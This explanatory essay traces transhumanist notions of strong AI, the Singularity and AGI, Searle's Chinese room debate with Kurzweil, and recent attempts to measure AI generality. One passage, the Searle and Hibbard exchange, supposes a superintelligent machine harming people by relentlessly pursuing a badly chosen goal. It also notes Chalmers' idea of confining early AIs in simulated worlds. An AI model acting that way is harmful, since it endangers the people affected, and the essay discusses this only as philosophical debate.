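# Strong AI and the Singularity in transhumanist thought, and how they differ from narrow AI

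## What transhumanists mean by strong AI and the Singularity

In transhumanist writing, strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across the full range of intellectual abilities. The Singularity is the transformation that many transhumanists expect to follow once strong AI exists. They contrast both with narrow AI, which performs a particular function, often better than people do, but cannot apply that ability to unrelated tasks. For example, a program that plans routes for delivery vans can outperform human dispatchers at that job but cannot write a letter to a customer.

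This sense of "strong AI" comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The term has an older sense in philosophy, where John Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind.

### Transhumanism and its writers on AI

Transhumanism is a movement whose members believe that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, such as aging, disease and the fixed capacity of the brain. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957 for humanity "transcending" itself while remaining human. The modern sense dates from a 1990 essay by the British philosopher Max More. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More recalls that he meant philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form" through science and technology.

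The *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) formally defines transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. The movement affirms the "possibility and desirability" of fundamentally improving the human condition, above all through technologies that eliminate aging and enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. The field studies the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies. Transhumanists call a being posthuman if its basic capacities exceed ours so far that it is no longer unambiguously human. Bostrom says a posthuman could be a heavily augmented person, a mind copied from a brain into a computer, or an entirely synthetic intelligence.

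Six writers did most to shape what transhumanists think about AI. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was a science-fiction novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power would equal a brain's and called intelligent robots humanity's "mind children". Max More co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the Extropy Institute, which developed around it, was the first explicitly transhumanist organization. Ray Kurzweil popularized the Singularity with forecasts based on trends in computing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later, at Oxford, wrote the best-known book on the dangers of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued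 that an AI able to improve itself could quickly surpass its makers.

A person can be a transhumanist without believing in the Singularity. More insists that no specific prediction is essential to the philosophy. He describes some transhumanists who expect a one-time jump when superintelligence arrives, and some who expect a continuous acceleration driven by computing power. Others expect neither and think different technologies will advance at different speeds, with slow periods as well as fast ones. In 2003 Bostrom found that transhumanists differed widely in how probable they thought a singularity was, though almost all who expected one placed it in the 21st century.

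### How the words arose

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being well defined, as 1/*x* does when *x* reaches zero. The first known use of the word for human history is in Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the Hungarian-American mathematician who had died the year before. Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond it, human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark takes up one sentence, in a passage about whether later generations would still value science, and it has no intelligent machines in it. (More dates the conversation itself to 1958, which cannot be right, since von Neumann died in February 1957.)

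The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected it to design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that "the survival of man" depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one before 2000.

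Vinge used von Neumann's word for Good's idea. By his own account he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a column he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the transition to the center of a black hole, which nobody can see into. His complaint was partly professional, since a novelist who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress. In a 2001 interview, Vinge said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing" as his own. Von Neumann had imagined technology in general becoming too advanced to follow, while Vinge thought the fundamental reason people would be unable to follow it was that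 technology would create something smarter than a human being.

Ten years after the *Omni* column, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set out the idea at length for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He listed four routes by which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
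- The connection between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only one of these routes is an AI project in the ordinary sense. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and writers now use the term for any attempt to raise human intelligence instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought this was very likely the easier approach, because the hardest problems of development are already solved in humans. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. Someone can therefore expect the Singularity, in Vinge's sense, without expecting strong AI.

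He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this sort of thing "in thirty years" for thirty years. He based the forecast mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes depend. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

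Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast failed. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the time might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If so, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computers kept getting more powerful, so that sign of failure did not appear. Its absence is evidence against one way the forecast could fail, but does not show that the rest of it is right. As of December 2026, the forecast window has four years left.

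Vinge insisted that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He thought that without it, the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the term "Singularity" to a mass readership and gave 2045 as its date. Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition emphasizes the pace of change, though his account also includes superhuman machines. The book also popularized the contrast between strong and narrow AI.

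AI researchers have largely replaced the phrase "strong AI" with "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which means AI that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, usually about as well as a human. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. The researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel arrived at it independently a few years later, and Goertzel co-edited a book with that title in 2007. The term had the advantage of avoiding Searle's question about minds.

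"Superintelligence" spread in the same years, chiefly through Bostrom, who used the term in a 1998 paper and as the title of a widely read 2014 book. He defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the FAQ, he had earlier listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these domains, so a machine that excelled at mathematics but lacked social skills would not qualify. The FAQ gives "ultraintelligence" as a synonym, and the two definitions are very close.

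### Three meanings of "Singularity"

By 2007 people were using "the Singularity" for several different claims, often at once. In an essay for MIRI's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) complained of this "Singularity paste" and separated three schools of thought. He gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the school Yudkowsky called accelerating change is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in this school. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to 2099 accepts this strong claim but has to reject the strong claims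 of the other two schools, because she assumes that she can predict what happens after minds smarter than hers arrive and that those minds will improve computers no faster than human engineers did.

The second school is called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole that no light can cross from the inside. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that better brains of any kind would make the future fundamentally different from the present. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you played as well as Deep Blue. This view is compatible with believing that technology is slowing down, that the first superhuman mind is five centuries away, and that it will be unable to improve its own design. But the chess example does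 not fully support the strong claim, because a club player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still say with great confidence who will win.

The intelligence explosion, an idea that Good proposed and Yudkowsky shares, is a feedback process. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence leads to further improvements. People with computer interfaces in their brains, for example, would probably use their greater intelligence to design better interfaces. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits. Someone can accept this and still think that graphs of past progress prove nothing, because the feedback begins only when the improved minds take over the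 work of design. They can also deny that the outcome is unknowable, if they think the builders of the first such machine can choose its goals. Yudkowsky's research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people, would have little point if nobody could foresee anything about how a superintelligence will behave.

Yudkowsky concluded that the three core claims support one another, while the three strong claims tend to conflict. Bostrom had made part of the same point in the FAQ, noting that unpredictability is logically distinct from abruptness and needs its own argument. For example, a world could change beyond recognition in a week even if everyone had predicted the change.

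Yudkowsky classed Vinge's view as the event horizon and called this the original meaning of "Singularity", but readers of Vinge's 1993 essay could take any of the three meanings from it. The essay opens by calling the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the century. It describes the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", which is the event horizon. In one passage Vinge calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, but a few pages later he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway", which is Good's intelligence explosion. More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted the essay in *The Transhumanist Reader*, next to a critical discussion of it by Bostrom, More and others.

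Some later writers have deliberately recombined the claims. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the Singularity as a radical break in human history, set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, that takes at most about a decade and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. This definition is clear enough but hard to defend, since each of its four elements needs its own evidence. For example, proof that AI had overtaken people in every field would establish the trigger, but not the speed or the unpredictability.

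The differences have begun to matter outside transhumanist circles because prominent people now say the Singularity is under way. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and added that the transition was part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. Altman was describing accelerating change, whereas Vinge's test is whether superhuman intelligence has arrived.

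### The kinds of AI compared

The terms for kinds of AI overlap because some describe breadth and others describe level of ability. "Narrow" means that a system handles a limited range of tasks, however well it performs them. "AGI" also refers mainly to breadth, with human ability as a rough standard. "Strong AI" sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Every superintelligence is therefore strong AI, but a machine that only matched people in every area would be strong AI without being a superintelligence.

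| Term | Breadth | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One function or a few related ones | Any level, often above the best humans |
| AGI | A wide range of cognitive tasks | Usually about human |
| Strong AI (Kurzweil's sense) | The whole range of human intelligence | Human or higher |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all domains of interest | Far above human |

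## Whether strong AI means having a mind or matching human ability

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, used "strong AI" for a thesis about minds, while Ray Kurzweil uses it for a level of ability. A machine could reach Kurzweil's level while philosophers still disagreed about whether it understood anything.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished two views of computer models of thinking. Weak AI, in his sense, is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because writing a theory as a program lets researchers state and test it more precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program really understands and has other mental states, and that the program therefore explains how people think. Searle had no objection to weak AI but set out to refute strong AI.

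Kurzweil judges machines by the range of things they can do. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he wrote that skeptics would be able to point to what computers lacked until the machines matched human intelligence "in every dimension". In a 2006 paper for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, he described strong AI as artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence. This is a higher standard than matching it, but Kurzweil expects little time to pass between the two. He expects a machine with human powers of pattern recognition to combine them at once with the advantages computers already have, such as speed, accurate memory and the ability to copy knowledge instantly from one machine to another.

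Neither standard includes consciousness. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) discussed strong AI in a chapter on technology, alongside a "narrow AI sampler". He addressed whether computers can be conscious in later chapters, one of which contains his answer to Searle.

### The Chinese room

Searle took as his example some programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Did he eat the hamburger? The story does not say, but any reader will answer no. Schank's programs could give that answer too, because they contained general information about what happens in restaurants. Searle asked whether a program of this kind would understand the story even if its answers were perfect, and he tested the idea by imagining that he did the computer's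 work himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is alone in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
4. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
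5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His English and Chinese answers look equally good to them, but he knows that the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about.

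Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, he has the same inputs, outputs and rules as the computer but does not understand a word of Chinese, so the computer has nothing that would let it understand either. A better program would not help, because a person could follow its rules without understanding Chinese too. Searle was more careful about whether programs explain human thought. He claimed only that nobody had given a reason to believe people understand English by manipulating symbols, and he admitted he had not proved that they don't.

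The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* adds that if Searle is right, passing for a human in typed conversation (the Turing test) cannot show that a machine understands. The theory that human minds are information-processing systems would also be false, and minds would have to come from biological processes.

Searle held that brains are machines and that they think. He is often misread as saying that no machine could ever think. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied having said that a computer could not be conscious because it has transistors instead of neurons. He argued that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, and that anything else that causes it must have the same causal power. An artificial brain might have that power, but he thought it could not come just from running a program.

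### The systems reply and Kurzweil's version of it

The most common answer to Searle, which he heard from colleagues at Berkeley, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man in the room does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols.

Searle responded to the systems reply by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still does not understand Chinese. A defender might say that his head now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the two are not remotely alike, since the English one knows that the story is about hamburgers and the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also thought that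 the reply would attribute understanding too widely. A stomach can be described as processing information too, so he asked why anyone who accepted the reply should not credit stomachs with understanding.

Searle's response is weaker than it first appears because it assumes that if any part of the man understood Chinese, the man would too, which defenders of the systems reply deny. But the main reason for thinking that the system understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

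After Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, Kurzweil gave his own reply in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He compared the man to a computer's central processor, which is only a small part of a larger system. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He argued that the understanding is spread across the entire program and the billions of notes the man would need to make, just as a person's is spread across the connections in the brain. He added that the program would fill billions of pages and take the man millions of years to follow.

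Searle replied that the length of the program did not matter. The man fails to understand because nothing in the rules connects the symbols to what they mean, and nothing in the rest of the system does either. The example of neurons shows that a whole can understand when none of its parts do, so the man's ignorance does not prove that the system lacks understanding. However, the example does not show that the room understands, since brains may have some relevant property that the room lacks.

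Kurzweil also argued that Searle had contradicted himself by imagining a computer that answers questions in Chinese convincingly without understanding the language. In Kurzweil's view, a competent questioner would soon expose a computer that did not understand. This is why he gives so much weight to the Turing test, on which he later made a public bet. But the argument depends on what "understand" means. If it means being able to use a language competently in any conversation, Kurzweil is right by definition. Searle also meant the experience of understanding, which he has when he reads English but not when he shuffles Chinese symbols, and a computer might use a language competently without that experience.

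They had the same disagreement about copying brains. Searle argued that simulating a process is not the same as carrying it out. A computer simulation of a stomach, for example, cannot digest a pizza. Kurzweil answered that a well-designed artificial stomach could, and that he had in mind "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, which would do what the brain does. Searle objected that this phrase obscures the question of whether such a re-creation would be conscious. A pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person in producing the answers to sums, but it doesn't produce the conscious thoughts a person has while working them out.

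Two years later, in a new response, Kurzweil argued that by Searle's reasoning the human brain has no understanding either, since its chemical signals are as meaningless in themselves as the symbols in a computer. Angelica (2001), who worked with Kurzweil, posted excerpts from the response on a transhumanist mailing list. Searle could reply that the brain's chemistry, unlike a program's formal structure, causes understanding. But he could not say which features of the chemistry do this, and he described them as largely unknown. In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, Moravec (1999) wrote that the Chinese room exposed a wide gap between the intuitions of traditional Western philosophy and the findings of the new sciences of mind.

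### Ability and mind as separate questions

How much a machine can do and whether it has a mind are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations:

| | No mind | A mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow ability** | An adding machine, or a program that plans delivery routes | A computer copy of a mouse's brain that feels hunger and pain but can do only what a mouse can (hypothetical) |
| **General ability** | A program that can do any intellectual work a person can, with no understanding or experience (hypothetical) | A human being, or a conscious computer copy of a human brain (hypothetical) |

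Strong AI in Kurzweil's sense is any machine in the bottom row. Searle's strong AI thesis is that the right program would be enough to put a machine in the right-hand column. The table shows that the ideas are distinct, but people disagree about which combinations could exist. Kurzweil claims that a competent questioner would always expose a machine that lacked understanding. If so, no machine could belong in the bottom left. Searle thought that any computer that gained general ability through programming alone would belong there. *Kurzweil debate on consciousness* (2017) transcribes a 2006 debate about this combination, in which Kurzweil and the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter discussed "super-intelligent robotic 'zombies'", meaning machines with great ability and no inner life.

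Many introductions to AI use "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, but Searle's weak AI is the view that computers are useful for studying the mind. It does not concern how many tasks a machine can perform. The route planner is narrow AI, but it does not help anyone study the mind. Neuroscientists might one day copy a whole human brain into a computer to test their theories. That use would fit Searle's weak AI, but the copy would have a wide range of abilities.

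The meaning of "weak AI" changed in stages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it as the view that computers merely simulate thought, and Tim Tyler, in a talk arguing against the term "strong AI", describes it as the hypothesis that machines only act as if they have minds. Both descriptions are still about minds, but neither mentions research. Morgan (2018), in *Yesterday's tomorrow today*, found that the terms had since spread well beyond philosophy. People now use "weak AI" when they are interested in what a system does and "strong AI" when they are interested in what kind of thing it is. Morgan divides weak AI into specific and general intelligence, so even in this looser usage it need not be narrow.

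When people merge the terms, they can easily treat evidence about one question as evidence about the other. A post from The NESS (2024), a skeptics' group, described large language models such as ChatGPT as "narrow AI, not sentient in a human way", which combines two separate claims. You can test whether ChatGPT is narrow by giving it a wide variety of tasks, but you can't determine whether it is sentient that way, however many you use. The post added that such systems can be highly disruptive anyway, which is true whether or not they have experiences.

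In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2007), Ben Goertzel objected to Kurzweil's use of "strong AI" because Searle had already given the term a different meaning. He preferred "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He was otherwise sympathetic to Kurzweil, and defended the idea of a Singularity against the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He thought Kurzweil had worked out one plausible route to human-level AI very well, in which researchers emulate the human brain. But he also described another, in which the first human-level AI is quite unlike a human and operates in virtual worlds. "AGI" suits both routes, because researchers can use it for a machine with broad abilities without deciding whether its inner workings resemble a person's.

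### Whether a Singularity requires conscious machines

Every step in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is about what the machines produce. If a machine designs a faster chip, the next machine can use it whether or not the first understood what it was doing. The runaway Vinge predicted also depends on the computers' intelligence and not on their being awake, although he did write of computers that "wake up".

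The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) believes that Searle's argument fails, but in *The Singularity* he does not need to refute it to discuss an intelligence explosion. He stipulates that "intelligence" refers to behavior, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. He writes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

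The Chinese room gives no reason to doubt that computers could produce such outputs. Searle assumed that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, and his argument depends on this assumption. Even if he is right about understanding, Good's machines could still design their successors. Good's argument may fail for other reasons, for example if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

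Other critics of AI pose a more direct threat because they deny that computers can do everything people do. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that human thinking consists of following rules. If any of them is right, some programs transhumanists are counting on may never match people. Chalmers answered that a Singularity does not require an ordinary computer. If brains depend on unusual physical processes, engineers might build machines that use the same processes.

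Searle thought that consciousness mattered a great deal to whether superintelligence would be dangerous. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he dismissed the prospect of computers rising up and killing people. He accepted that a computer can fly a plane or win at chess without being conscious. But he argued that a machine could not be malicious without real motives, or have real motives without consciousness.

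Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, disagreed with Searle and argued that the danger lies in what machines do. Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thinks the cars hate pedestrians. Hibbard expected far greater dangers from a machine that ran the whole world economy, and he pointed out that competing humans could use such machines carelessly. Hibbard's argument is stronger. Searle's argument counts against a machine that wants to hurt people, but just as a chess program can win without wanting anything, a machine can cause harm by effectively carrying out a badly chosen goal.

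### Where consciousness matters to transhumanists

Many transhumanists hope to take part in the Singularity themselves, so they cannot set aside the question of consciousness. One way to take part would be uploading, which means copying the structure of a person's brain into a computer and running it there. Chalmers thinks anyone considering this should ask whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. If the upload has no experiences, it might talk to your friends and do your job well, but you would arguably no longer exist.

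Philosophers disagree about the first question, and no instrument can detect consciousness directly. Searle and others with a biological theory hold that consciousness depends on the physical makeup of brains. Functionalists hold that it depends on how a system is organized, so a computer with the right organization would be conscious. Chalmers is a functionalist in this sense, and supports the view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain piece by piece.

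Suppose a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with tiny devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until none of the original brain is left. The person's behavior never changes, and at every stage they say that they are fully conscious. Their experience might vanish all at once, but then a single neuron would make the difference between a rich inner life and none at all. It might fade gradually, but then a person could lose their color vision, for example, and still sincerely insist that everything looked the same. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

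Chalmers's argument assumes that a device can reproduce everything a neuron does. If it cannot, the surgeons cannot carry out the procedure. A biological theorist can also accept that people might be badly wrong about their own experience in such strange circumstances. Even if Chalmers is right, he has shown only that a close copy of a brain would be conscious. A machine that matched human abilities in an entirely different way might not be, so strong AI in Kurzweil's sense would not by itself show whether uploading was safe.

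Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the person who was uploaded. In his 1999 review for The New York Review of Books, Searle asked: if a person's program runs on new hardware while the old body is still alive, which one is the person? He also asked which of a million copies would get to vote, and which would own the house. Kurzweil had written that immortality would be a matter of making backups often enough. But a backup saves a person's life only if the one who wakes up from it is that person, rather than a new person with the same memories.

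Some transhumanists care less about their own survival than about humanity's successors, such as Moravec's "mind children". Kurzweil, in his reply to Lanier, described evolution as moving toward greater intelligence, creativity, beauty and love. If the machines feel nothing, they cannot love, however intelligent they become. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for an imagined society full of economic and technological marvels, with nobody to benefit from them.

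If the machines have experiences, people will have moral obligations to them. Chalmers suggested that researchers test early human-level AIs inside simulated worlds, where they could do little harm. But if the AIs had undesirable traits and were conscious, he thought switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide. He proposed that the researchers instead slow the simulation down while they worked on other systems.

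## What separates narrow AI from general intelligence

Narrow AI differs from general intelligence in breadth. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defined narrow AI as AI that performs "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence", at human level or better. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits this definition. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) observe that although such programs do some things better than humans, people usually rank them below humans because humans can do many more things.

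### Four tests of generality

"Breadth" can mean several things, and a system may have some of them without the others. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- How many kinds of task can the system do now?
- Can it use what it learned from one task when it meets a different one?
- Can it learn a new task from experience or instructions, or do engineers have to redesign it?
- When it takes on new work, does the ability to adapt lie in the program or in the people who adapt it?

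Deep Blue does badly on all four. It played only chess. It searched about 200 million positions a second on chips IBM had designed for the game, and rated each position with a formula that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand. None of this would have let it play checkers, and it could not learn the rules. IBM's engineers could have built a checkers machine by reusing much of what they knew about searching through possible moves, but they would have been the ones transferring the knowledge, and the new machine would have been just as narrow.

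Ben Goertzel's examples of narrow AI, programs that drive cars or diagnose cancer, are less clear-cut. A driving program has to handle unfamiliar streets, weather and drivers, so it generalizes a great deal within its task. But engineers would probably have to collect new data, change the controls and retrain it before it could ride a motorcycle. A person who can drive already knows how traffic behaves and mainly needs to learn how to balance and steer.

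A cancer-diagnosis program might learn to recognize one kind of tumor from thousands of labeled scans. Researchers might then apply the same learning method to a second kind of tumor, then to a heart condition, and end up with a dozen successful programs. Each program is still narrow, and although the method looks general, people chose each problem, gathered and labeled the scans, and decided whether the results were good enough.

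The line between narrow AI and general intelligence is not sharp, because people also need help learning new tasks. A medical student spends years with teachers and textbooks before diagnosing anyone. But nobody has to redesign the student's brain for each new disease, and the student can combine knowledge of several diseases when a patient has symptoms that no textbook describes.

### How AI became less narrow

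In 2005 Kurzweil expected narrow AI to "continue to become less narrow". Developers would refine their methods, invent new algorithms and combine methods in one program, so that it could approach each problem in several ways, as people do. In his view, they would gradually build general intelligence from narrow parts.

He was right that AI would broaden, but the biggest gain came in a different way. Developers trained large language models on enormous amounts of text with the single objective of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The text included encyclopedias, computer code, translations and worked sums, and a model cannot predict all of it well without picking up some of the skills that people used to write it, even though the objective sounds as narrow as chess. For example, predicting the word after "The capital of Kenya is" requires a fact about geography, and predicting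 the last line of an unfamiliar sum requires some way of getting the answer. Developers then trained the models further to follow instructions, so users could get a new task done by describing it instead of writing a program.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Susan Schneider, who thinks chatbots have gone beyond the "calculator-like" intelligence of chess and Go programs and are moving toward general intelligence, though they have weaknesses that normal adults do not. Combining methods became important later, when developers connected language models to image processing, web search and software for taking actions. Kurzweil's forecast describes this stage quite well but does not explain how the models became broad in the first place.

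A model might also do thousands of tasks only because its training text contained examples of them all. To test whether models can learn something unfamiliar, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released a set of simple games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

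The scoring made those results look especially bad. For each level, the foundation divided the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squared the result. A model that took 100 actions where the person took 10 scored 1%, not 10%. But another result from the launch did show a failure to transfer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written it special software and 0% on a game it did not know, because the people who wrote the software had done the adapting that a general intelligence would do itself.

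By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work out unfamiliar games on its own. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with standard software that let it keep notes, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

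The choice of software clearly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". But the article's title overstates the adapter's role. ARC Prize says the adapter improves the model's memory and has no strategies for particular games. If nobody changes the adapter between games, it is reasonable to treat it and the model as one system that learned the games without redesign.

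When OpenAI launched the model, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on it as the first AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's organizers did not accept their own test as proof of that, because its games are closed, deterministic puzzles and the real world is open-ended. The result is strong evidence that models can learn tasks they have not seen before, but weaker evidence about running a business or raising a child, where the rules keep changing and there is no fixed endpoint.

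### How researchers measure breadth

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "levels of AGI" that treated breadth and performance as separate dimensions. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, which was narrow and strong, and the early language model GPT-2, which was perhaps general and weak. The levels compare general systems with skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled people, an "expert" AGI at the 90th, and a superintelligent one outperforms everyone. Even in a 2025 update, the researchers thought AI had reached only the "emerging" level, below competent.

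The scheme was useful because it stopped people from treating every improvement in performance as progress toward generality. But "a wide range" is vague, so two people could apply the same levels to the same system and disagree about whether it qualified.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They specify the required range with a list of ten broad abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and divides those into many narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for each of the ten abilities and made each worth 10% of the total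 score. They count a system that scores 100% as an AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing and proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning and understanding other minds | 0% | 7% |
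| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Understanding speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
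| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. One memory test question is about the plot of a movie the user showed the system the previous weekend. Developers work around the weakness by giving a model everything it might need, such as an entire codebase, at the start of each task. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a gap in another. They think the approach becomes too expensive and unreliable when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

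In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official figure for the much stronger models released since. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, expects the rest of the gap to close soon. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that closing it would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja gave a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

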